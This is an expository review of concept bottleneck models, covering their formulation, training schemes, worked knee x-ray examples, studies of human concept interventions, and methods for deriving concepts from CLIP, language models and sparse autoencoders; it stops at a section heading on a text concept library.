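# Concept bottleneck models and the cost of extending them to generative models

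## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. It first uses an input, such as an image, to predict a set of concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise. It then computes the answer from those predictions alone. A person can therefore read the predicted concepts, correct any that are wrong, and have the model recompute the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and standard form.

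"Concept Bottleneck Models" uses knee x-rays as its main example. Radiologists rate the severity of osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint, on a scale called the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, based on signs such as bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, and hardened bone near the joint. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from the pixels. It may grade well, but a radiologist who doubts the result cannot find out whether the network detected a bone spur, or what grade it would have given without one. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network turns the x-ray into a number for each sign, and another part predicts the grade from those numbers alone.

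The idea predates the name. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, 2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits of a face, such as gender, age and hair colour, then compared the trait scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, 2009) used 85 attributes to describe 50 kinds of animal, so that a system could recognise an animal from its description without any training pictures of it. End-to-end networks, which learn the whole path from input to answer, soon overtook such systems in accuracy. This left the impression that named intermediate steps reduce accuracy, which Koh and colleagues set out to test with modern networks.

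### Explaining a model afterwards, or building the explanation in

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network does after it has been trained without regard to explanation. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover a concept from the network's internal activity. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, relay the main worry about probes, which is that a separately trained probe for "bone spur" may have found a correlation that the network never uses. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects more generally that a separate explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Age and criminal history correlate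 with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even if the software never uses race.

An inherently interpretable model is built so that its explanation is part of its own computation. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the interpretable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them has a direct effect on the output. A concept bottleneck model meets this requirement because its last step receives only the concept values.

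Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ask for more. They built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer, and they define inherent interpretability by five conditions:

- The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output.
- The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone edits a variable.
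- Training has prepared the model for edits of that kind.
- The description of each variable fits what the variable encodes.
- The named variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder openly.

An explanation can correctly describe how a model uses a variable but mislabel what the variable means. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Edits to it would have exactly the predicted effect, but the name would still be incomplete. The network as a whole also isn't readable, because the part that turns pixels into "bone spur: 0.8" is an ordinary deep network, as opaque as any other.

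### The formula and three ways to train it

Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for its $k$ concept labels (the annotations that record which concepts are present) and $y$ for the correct answer. A function $g$ maps the input to $k$ concept values, and a function $f$ maps those values to the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) = f(g(x)).$$

Almost any network can be converted into a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to $k$ units, one per concept, and add a loss term that penalizes each unit for differing from its concept label. The labels are needed only during training, because afterwards the model predicts the concept values itself.

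The task loss $L_Y$ measures how far the answer is from $y$, and the concept loss $L_C$ adds up how far each concept value is from its label. Koh and colleagues compare three training schemes, each of which sums the losses over the training examples.

- Independent training fits the two parts separately: $g$ minimises $\sum L_C(g(x), c)$ and $f$ minimises $\sum L_Y(f(c), y)$. During training $f$ receives only the true labels, although in use it will receive predictions.
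- Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $f$ to its outputs by minimising $\sum L_Y(f(\hat{g}(x)), y)$. This lets $f$ adapt to the mistakes that $g$ tends to make.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising $\sum \left[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \right]$.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily joint training penalizes wrong concepts relative to wrong answers. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training, and nothing pushes the middle layer to match any concept. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, the concept values can drift from their labels wherever that makes the answer more accurate, which weakens the claim that the values represent the concepts they are named after.

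### A worked example

Take an invented knee model with three concepts, each valued between 0 and 1, and a linear last step:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \text{spurs} + 1.2 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.4 \times \text{hardening}.$$

For one x-ray, $g$ produces the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Each concept contributes its value times its weight:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution | Share of score |
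|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 48% |
| Narrowing | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Hardening | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 5% |
| Constant | – | – | 0.10 | 7% |
| Score | | | 1.50 | 100% |

If a radiologist decides that the spur is only a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, the score falls by exactly 0.72, to 0.78. She can know that before she reruns the model. (Percentages are convenient only while every contribution is positive. With negative weights some contributions cancel, and the raw numbers are the safer thing to read.)

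We can use the same figures to see the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the annotations record spurs and narrowing as present, hardening as absent, and the grade as 2. With squared errors, the task loss is $(1.5-2)^2 = 0.25$ and the concept loss is $0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.33$. At $\lambda = 1$, the joint loss is 0.58, and the concept term makes up more than half of it. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the joint loss is about 0.253 and the concept term makes up roughly one per cent, so correcting the concept predictions would barely reduce the loss that training minimizes.

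This kind of reading requires the last step to be linear, as it is in Koh and colleagues' bird model. Their knee model uses a small three-layer network, in which the effect of a bone spur can depend on the other signs, so learning what a concept does requires changing it and recomputing the prediction. Madsen and colleagues describe the original formulation as linear, but this is true only of the bird model.

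### The founding results

The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit, and put no patient in both the training and test sets. They started with 18 clinical signs and dropped the eight that were absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, narrowing and hardening at different places in the joint. Some of these labels are less reliable, because the study assessed signs other than narrowing only in participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers assumed those signs were absent in everyone else. They also merged the two lowest grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

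The second dataset holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had annotated 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, but they often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and applied the result to every bird of that species. They then kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds, choosing the most accurate model that still predicted concepts well. Concepts carry more weight in the bird loss than 0.01 suggests, because the loss sums 112 concept terms.

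Lower is better throughout this table of results. Knee errors are root mean square errors, and bird errors are the fraction of wrong predictions.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.093 (probe) |
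| Multitask network | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the joint model did slightly better than the standard one. On the bird task, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, and the independent and sequential models made over a third more mistakes than the standard network. Koh and colleagues call the models comparable overall, which is fair for the knee task but slightly overstates how well the bottleneck models did on birds.

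The multitask network learned to predict the same concept labels as a side task, but it did not have to base its answer on those predictions. It beat every bottleneck model on birds and came close to the best on knees. Some of the knee bottleneck model's advantage over the standard network may therefore come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues tested the post-hoc alternative by training linear probes to recover the concepts from the standard network. On birds, the probes had about three times the concept error of the bottleneck models (0.093 against 0.031 to 0.034). A network trained on the concept labels is expected to do better here, but the gap is large enough to support their practical advice to train on the concepts when they are known in advance. However, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network could achieve a low concept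 error by recognising the species and inferring the attributes from it, without examining features such as the wings.

The bottleneck had clearer advantages in two further tests. On the knee task, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it, though this did not hold for birds. The other test used training images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, and test images with the backgrounds shuffled. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

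Koh and colleagues also sketch why a bottleneck might help at all. In a simple linear setting with independent training and very many examples, they bound the bottleneck model's excess error, relative to the standard model's, by

$$\frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. With a tenth as many concepts as input dimensions, and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bound is about 0.18. So a few clean concepts help when the answers are noisy. Predicting from real x-rays is not a linear regression problem, so the formula is only a hint about that case.

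Later work has mostly used the bird photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) examined 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the bird photographs and 6 used the knee x-rays. The accuracy gap also remains, but its size depends heavily on the underlying image network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reported 85.47% accuracy on a 100-category image task, compared with 91.30% for a plain linear classifier on the same image features. With a stronger image network, the best pairing scored 96.14%, compared with 96.56% for the linear classifier.

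### What the design leaves open

High accuracy is no evidence that concept values represent what their names describe. When Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, models built from purely linear steps still scored above 85% on the 100-category task. The concept values carried useful information that their names did not describe, which researchers call leakage.

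A short list of concepts can also leave out information that the answer needs. In $f(g(x))$, the answer depends on the input only through the concepts, and ten signs do not describe everything in an x-ray. Koh and colleagues consider adding a side channel, a direct path from input to answer that bypasses the concepts, which might keep the model accurate even when the list is incomplete. But a radiologist who deletes the bone spur from the concept values then cannot be sure she has removed its influence, because the side channel may carry it too.

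Both problems grow when the output is an image or a text instead of one label. Radiologists assess the knee grade directly from signs like the ten in the model, so a short list covers much of what the grade depends on. No comparable list exists for everything in a photograph or a paragraph. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues assembled more than 33,000 concepts and still added unlabelled components to represent what the named ones miss. It is much harder for a generator than for the knee model to determine how much of the output the named concepts can account for, how many labels and how much computing power they require, and how much capability is lost by using them.

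## Correcting concepts by hand, and whether this helps people

Researchers call it an intervention when a person overwrites a concept value and has the model recompute its answer. The model reruns only its last stage, not the stage that turned the x-ray into concept values.

Take the invented knee model from the previous section, where the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × spurs + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.4 × hardening, and give it a second x-ray. This knee has spurs and narrowing but no hardening, and its true grade is 2. The model misses most of the narrowing, and a radiologist then works through the list:

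| Step | Spurs | Narrowing | Hardening | Score | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own values | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1 |
| She sets narrowing to 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.15 | 2 |
| She sets spurs to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.24 | 2 |
| She sets hardening to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 2 |

The first correction fixes the grade. The other two are just as accurate, but together they move the score slightly further from 2. Once every concept is right, the remaining error comes from the last stage, so correcting concepts can't remove it.

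An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the knee. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Making a healthy knee swell would not cause arthritis, but entering swelling that the model had missed could still make its grade more accurate. So "without the spur, the grade would have been 1" describes how the model behaves and does not predict how removing the spur would affect the patient.

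### How far corrections reduce the error

In the original experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist with a program that replaced predicted concept values with the recorded labels. For knee x-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error in the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

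The independently trained knee model was slightly less accurate than the sequential and joint models before any correction, but more accurate than both once all ten concepts were correct. Corrections supply true labels, and only the independent model's last stage had been trained on those. A joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ got slightly worse when the program corrected it. Replacing the three-layer last stage with a linear one also made corrections less effective, and the researchers could not explain why.

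In the sequential and joint bird models, the last stage takes logits as input, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, and "true" has no obvious value on that scale. Koh and colleagues therefore set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores if it was present and the 5th if it was absent. When they fed probabilities to the last stage of a joint model instead, corrections worked better, but the model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

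Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the bird classification error to zero. This result is less impressive because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs with concepts labelled by dermatologists, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every correction. For skin models with sequential or joint training, corrections raised the average error. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of skin concepts is too short. Their tests on artificial data are consistent with this, since full correction still left an error of about 13% when half the relevant concepts were missing from the list.

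### Choosing which concept to correct

Checking all 112 attributes to name one bird is impractical, so it matters which concepts a person corrects first. Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the error when they corrected bird concepts in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about, which were those with predicted values closest to 0.5.

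Uncertainty alone ignores whether a concept matters to the answer. Another of their rules therefore scores each concept by how much the answer would be expected to change if someone looked up the concept's true value:

$$s_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat{y}).$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the concept value, read as the probability that the concept is present, and $D$ measures how far the new prediction is from the old one. In the linear knee model, where the prediction is a single number, the expected size of the change is $2 w \hat{c}(1-\hat{c})$ for a concept with weight $w$. For the x-ray above, this gives 0.16 for spurs, 0.38 for narrowing and 0.07 for hardening. The radiologist should check narrowing first because it has the largest expected change, and correcting it did fix the grade.

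On the skin photographs, this rule did best among those that don't need the true labels, though it beat random order by less than it did on birds. It has to run the last stage $2k+2$ times for $k$ concepts, or 226 times for a bird, which still takes little time compared with the expert's work. Sharing a budget of corrections across many cases reduced the error more than giving each case an equal number, because the expert could skip the easy ones.

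Some concepts take more expertise to check than others. On a chest x-ray, a layperson can spot a fracture or a support device, while other signs need a radiologist. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) scores each concept by adding its uncertainty to its influence on the answer and subtracting the cost of asking about it, then queries the concept with the highest score. With five queries per case, this method was 5–10% more accurate than competing methods on bird, chest x-ray and knee datasets.

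### Training a model to respond to correction

Ordinary training gives a model no reason to improve when someone corrects it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, simulate corrections during training and penalize wrong answers more heavily after them. If $L_0$ is the loss before $T$ additional corrections and $L_T$ the loss after them, the model minimizes

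$$\frac{L_0 + \gamma^T L_T}{1 + \gamma^T}, \qquad \gamma \ge 1,$$

together with the usual concept loss. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and ten corrections, for example, the later loss counts about 2.6 times as much as the earlier one. The model also learns which concept to ask about next. It does so by imitating a rule that uses the true labels, available only in training, to pick the correction that most raises the probability of the right answer. The resulting model clearly beat earlier designs once corrections began, and it remained competitive without them.

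*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last stage with a language model that reads the names of the detected concepts, so a user can type "the eye color is white" or mention a feather that was never on the concept list. The method is partly intended for models that learn without concept labels. Their concept values are often so noisy, with so many concepts active at once, that editing individual numbers achieves little. Bird accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%. The drawback is that the last stage is now a 70-billion-parameter network, so nobody can work out the effect of a correction in advance, the way the radiologist could with the linear knee model.

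### Unusual inputs and wrong corrections

Corrections would be most useful on inputs unlike the training data, such as a blurry scan that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) by adding noise to bird photographs. Once every concept was corrected, a plain concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because each correction replaces a value with a fixed constant. Some other models, including the 2023 design trained on simulated corrections, represent each concept with a vector computed from the image. That vector keeps extra information even after someone corrects the concept, and on familiar inputs the extra information makes up for missing concepts. On noisy photographs, the noise distorted the extra information, and a standard model of this kind stayed well below its clean-photograph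 accuracy even with every concept corrected.

The remedy combines a fixed vector for each concept with an image-dependent part multiplied by $1 - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the concept prediction. At a predicted probability of 0.5, $H$ is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears, while at 0.99 about 92% of it remains. This works to the extent that strange inputs make the model uncertain. If an input produced confident but wrong concept predictions, most of the distorted information would still get through.

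People also make mistakes when they correct concepts, and a model that responds well to correction responds to their mistakes too. If the radiologist wrongly set spurs to 0 in the example above, the score would fall from 1.19 to 0.38 and the grade would fall to 0. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that the trained networks that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones.

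Even a careful person can enter a value that makes the answer worse. Shin and colleagues took bird photographs on which the model had every concept right, so corrections should have changed nothing. But they followed a common practice of entering zero for any part of the bird not visible in the photograph, and the error grew to more than seven times its original level. Koh and colleagues used the same convention for birds. Species-wide labels also cause problems. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but all of them are labelled that way. A user who correctly enters white for a black tern with white underparts may push the model towards the wrong species.

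### What happens with real users

A person has to find a concept in the image before correcting it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes and then guess the model's answer from an explanation based on those concepts.

| Concepts shown | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer guessed correctly |
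|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| None (example images) | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 nearly tripled the time participants took and did not help them predict the model's output. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64, while the standard bird model has 112.

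In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people correct a model's concepts. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on seven of them. Seven participants used sliders to change concepts, making 93 changes, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Accuracy was 78.6% for those who intervened and 78.0% for those who did not. Participants agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images where they changed no concepts. Where they did change one, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time, which is closer to the model's 70% accuracy. The researchers conclude that intervening helps people judge how far to trust the model, but participants may also have used the sliders when they already doubted the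 diagnosis.

In the same paper, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. They made better moves when they saw the concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, than when they saw the advice alone. Being able to edit the concepts did not significantly improve their moves further. In both experiments, people's edits often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers, except with a Blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately weakened. The edits helped much less than they had in simulations, though the groups were small and the sliders made it easy to enter in-between values for yes-or-no facts.

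### The 2026 decision-support study

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. Their two experiments had 705 participants after exclusions, all native English speakers from the UK. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the five most accurate in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

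Both models used six concepts, partly because of the findings on how many concepts people can handle. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on exactly eight of the ten each person saw. They assigned each participant to one of four levels of support: none, the model's label only, the label with its concepts, or the label with concepts that the participant could switch on and off to see whether the label changed.

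| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support beat having no support, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With birds, the two kinds that showed concepts beat having no support and the label alone did not, but neither of the two was significantly better than the label alone. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, so the best human-model teams scored only about three points higher than someone who accepted all its answers.

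Concepts reduced blind reliance in one case. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. With birds, the significant gains over no support came on items the model got right.

People who could edit concepts changed wrong ones more often than correct ones. With emails they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and with birds 33% and 5%. Editing made no difference to accuracy on emails. On birds, people were right on 88% of the items where they changed something and 79% of the others. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). Leaving them out raises bird accuracy in the editable condition to 86%, which is significantly better than with the label alone, though only just ($p = 0.049$).

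That last comparison is the main evidence that editing itself helps, but it is weak because it excludes passive participants from only one group. The remaining editors may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain everything. But motivation could well matter more for an unfamiliar task like telling sparrows apart. The bird experiment also lost 38% of its recruits to exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks and disproportionately in the group without support. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but restricting the analysis to those 400 did not change the results.

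Editing concepts did not make people trust the model more. Overall trust scores were similar with and without concepts, and people who edited them rated the model lower on whether it outperformed a novice. In the bird task, people were more confident in their own answers with editable concepts than with no support, but their confidence did not differ in the email task.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to see and people bother to use them. The two experiments cannot separate the effects of the first two conditions, because they differed in both the familiarity of the task and the clarity of the concepts. But there is some direct evidence that the email concepts were vague. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts, so a participant correcting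 an email's concepts often had no clearly right value to enter.

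## Where the concepts and their labels come from

Koh and colleagues took their concepts and labels from datasets that people had already annotated. Few such datasets exist because annotation takes so much work. The bird photographs alone needed about 3.7 million yes-or-no entries, and a specialist has to label each medical concept. Researchers have since found sources that require less human work, mostly other models. The resulting labels are only as accurate as the model that produced them, and often there are no human labels to check them against.

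### Concept banks for a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that someone has already trained and label only a small set of example images. For each concept they take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and run them through the network to get its internal vector for each image. They then fit a flat boundary between the two groups of vectors. The direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's vector $c_i$, and the vectors for all the concepts form a concept bank. If $f(x)$ is the network's internal vector for a new image, the concept value measures how far it extends in that direction:

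$$\hat{c}_i = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}.$$

A new linear final layer, with most of its weights at zero, computes the answer from these values. The original network does not change.

The example images can come from a different dataset than the one the network learned from. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from a separate dermatology collection, or about 800 labels at 100 images per concept. On birds, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many annotations as their method to reach similar accuracy.

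The first two rows of the table below give accuracy. The skin rows give the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

| Task | Concepts | Original network | Concepts only | With side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 everyday categories (CIFAR-100) | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions, first dataset | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
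| Skin lesions, second dataset | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

A bottleneck model with eight concepts performs about as well as the original network on the first of two skin datasets, but on the second the score drops from 0.821 to 0.736. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that it matches the network on both. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 18 points, probably because 170 general-purpose concepts can't separate similar categories.

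To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a side channel. After fixing the concept part, they train a second linear predictor on $f(x)$ and add its output to the score. This recovers most of the loss, but on CIFAR-100, 16 points of accuracy then depend on a path without named concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. Users can still switch off the side channel to see what the concepts predict alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mainly corrected wrong predictions, though they warn that it may dominate when the concept list is too short.

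A concept bank reads concepts out of the network in much the same way as the linear probes that Koh and colleagues tested, so its concept values may also be less accurate than those of a model trained on concept labels.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built concept banks without labelled images by using CLIP, a model that maps pictures and phrases to vectors and places a picture close to phrases that describe it. CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can then replace the one computed from 100 images. They took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". With 527 of these concepts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.520 to 0.600. CLIP was less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma, so the method works least well for concepts that need the most expensive expert labels.

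### Concepts proposed by a language model

The CLIP shortcut works only if the network being explained is CLIP's own image encoder. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this restriction and used GPT-3 to write the list of concepts. They gave it the name of each category and asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader classes it belongs to.

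The answers overlap and contain errors, so several filters follow. The researchers delete concepts longer than 30 characters, near-copies of a category name (a model that explains "lemon" by "lemon" explains nothing), near-duplicates of other concepts, and concepts that CLIP hardly detects in the training images. For each remaining concept, CLIP scores how well every training image matches the phrase. A new layer on top of the existing network then learns to reproduce that pattern of scores. If $q_i$ holds the layer's values for concept $i$ across all the images and $p_i$ holds CLIP's scores, both standardised, training maximises

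$$\text{sim}(q_i, p_i) = \frac{q_i^3 \cdot p_i^3}{\|q_i^3\| \, \|p_i^3\|},$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing gives most of the weight to images that clearly show the concept: an image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27, and one that is a single standard deviation above it enters as 1. A last filter removes any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

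Oikarinen and colleagues used 4,505 concepts to scale this to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training took at most 20 hours on one graphics processor, even for the largest datasets.

They also report 74.3% on birds against 59.6% for the post-hoc model, but the two methods started from networks with different scores. Their original bird network scored 76.7%, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 61.2% for theirs, although both groups took the same type of network from the same public collection. Compared with the original networks, their method lost 2.4 points and the post-hoc model lost 1.6.

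Researchers still use this method. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses similar prompts and gets an average of 26.4 concepts per CIFAR-100 category, of which 17.5 remain after filtering.

The weakness is that the language model generates its list from the category names, without using the images. For skin lesions, later researchers found that such lists included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which does not appear in the data. The name "label-free" is also slightly overstated, since CLIP's scores serve as labels. The 0.45 cut-off tests whether the new layer's outputs match CLIP's scores, and if CLIP scores a phrase incorrectly, the layer will learn the same error.

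### Concepts extracted from the network itself

A trained network must already have picked up on something useful in the images. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a project of MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, try to find out what that is and build the concept list from it. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an internal vector $a$ through a layer of units $h$, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{a}$. It minimises

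$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1,$$

averaged over the training images. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes total activity. On birds, about 8 of 512 units are active for a typical photograph. The hope is that each unit responds to one recognisable thing.

The units have no names, so the researchers show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a unit and ten that don't. Half of the second ten resemble the first ten, which encourages a specific name. GPT-4.1 proposes a name for the unit, and the researchers merge names that mean nearly the same thing.

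The name given to an autoencoder unit is only a guess about what the unit responds to. GPT-4.1 therefore labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, and a new concept layer trained on those labels serves as the bottleneck in place of the autoencoder's units. The loss skips any image-concept pair that GPT-4.1 did not label. The concept values in the finished model thus follow GPT-4.1's reading of the names, which may differ from what the original units responded to.

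Naming a concept costs about $0.02 and labelling it $0.14, for a total of roughly $45 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

De Santis and colleagues limit the model to an average of five concepts per prediction, so some predictions can use more. MIT News, in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026), reported the limit as five concepts per prediction. To calculate the average, the researchers take the size of each concept's contribution, count how many of the largest ones they need to reach 95% of the total, and average that count over all images and categories. They adjust the last step until the average is five. In the first knee example, the contributions were 0.72, 0.60 and 0.08. The two largest make up 94% of the total, so the count for that x-ray would be three.

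| Accuracy at an average of five concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Extracted concepts | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free concepts | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Much of the large lead over the label-free method comes from the strict limit on the number of concepts. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, the label-free model reached 71.1% on birds and the researchers' model reached 74.2%. De Santis told MIT News that uninterpretable models still outperform theirs.

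GPT-4.1's labels are a weak point. De Santis and colleagues found that they matched the human annotations of the bird photographs 69% of the time, though the human annotations are noisy, so the true accuracy could be higher. Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of a grid of 25 raised agreement to 74%, but doing that for ImageNet would have raised the labelling cost from $370 to $9,250. On skin images, GPT-4.1 sometimes named a unit after skin tone, probably because the highlighting meant to show the relevant region had slightly altered the picture. The method also needs more supervision than competing methods, because no single autoencoder setting worked on every dataset and the researchers had to inspect units by eye.

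Madsen and colleagues make the more basic objection that sparse autoencoders produce different sets of units from different random starting points. If so, each set is only one of several possible ways to divide up what the network has learned.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) gets its concepts from CLIP vectors in a similar way, then has a language model grade the named concepts and drops those that are hard to see, don't help tell categories apart, or describe shortcuts such as the background. This filtering probably improves the classifier, but it also removes shortcuts, which are among the most useful things to find for someone who wants to know what the original network had learned.

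*Caption Bottleneck Models*, published in July 2026, uses no concept list. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have an image-to-text model write several descriptions of each picture, usually five. They replace any category names with neutral words such as "the object" and train a text classifier on the result. They then recover concepts by deleting phrases from the descriptions and measuring how far the score for the right category falls. They call the design leakage-free by construction because the classifier never receives pixels. This rules out a direct path from the image, but a caption's wording can still hint at the category in ways that no listed phrase describes. The classifier is also a full language network, so it has the same drawback as the last stage of Chat-CBM.

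### Atlas: a concept library for text

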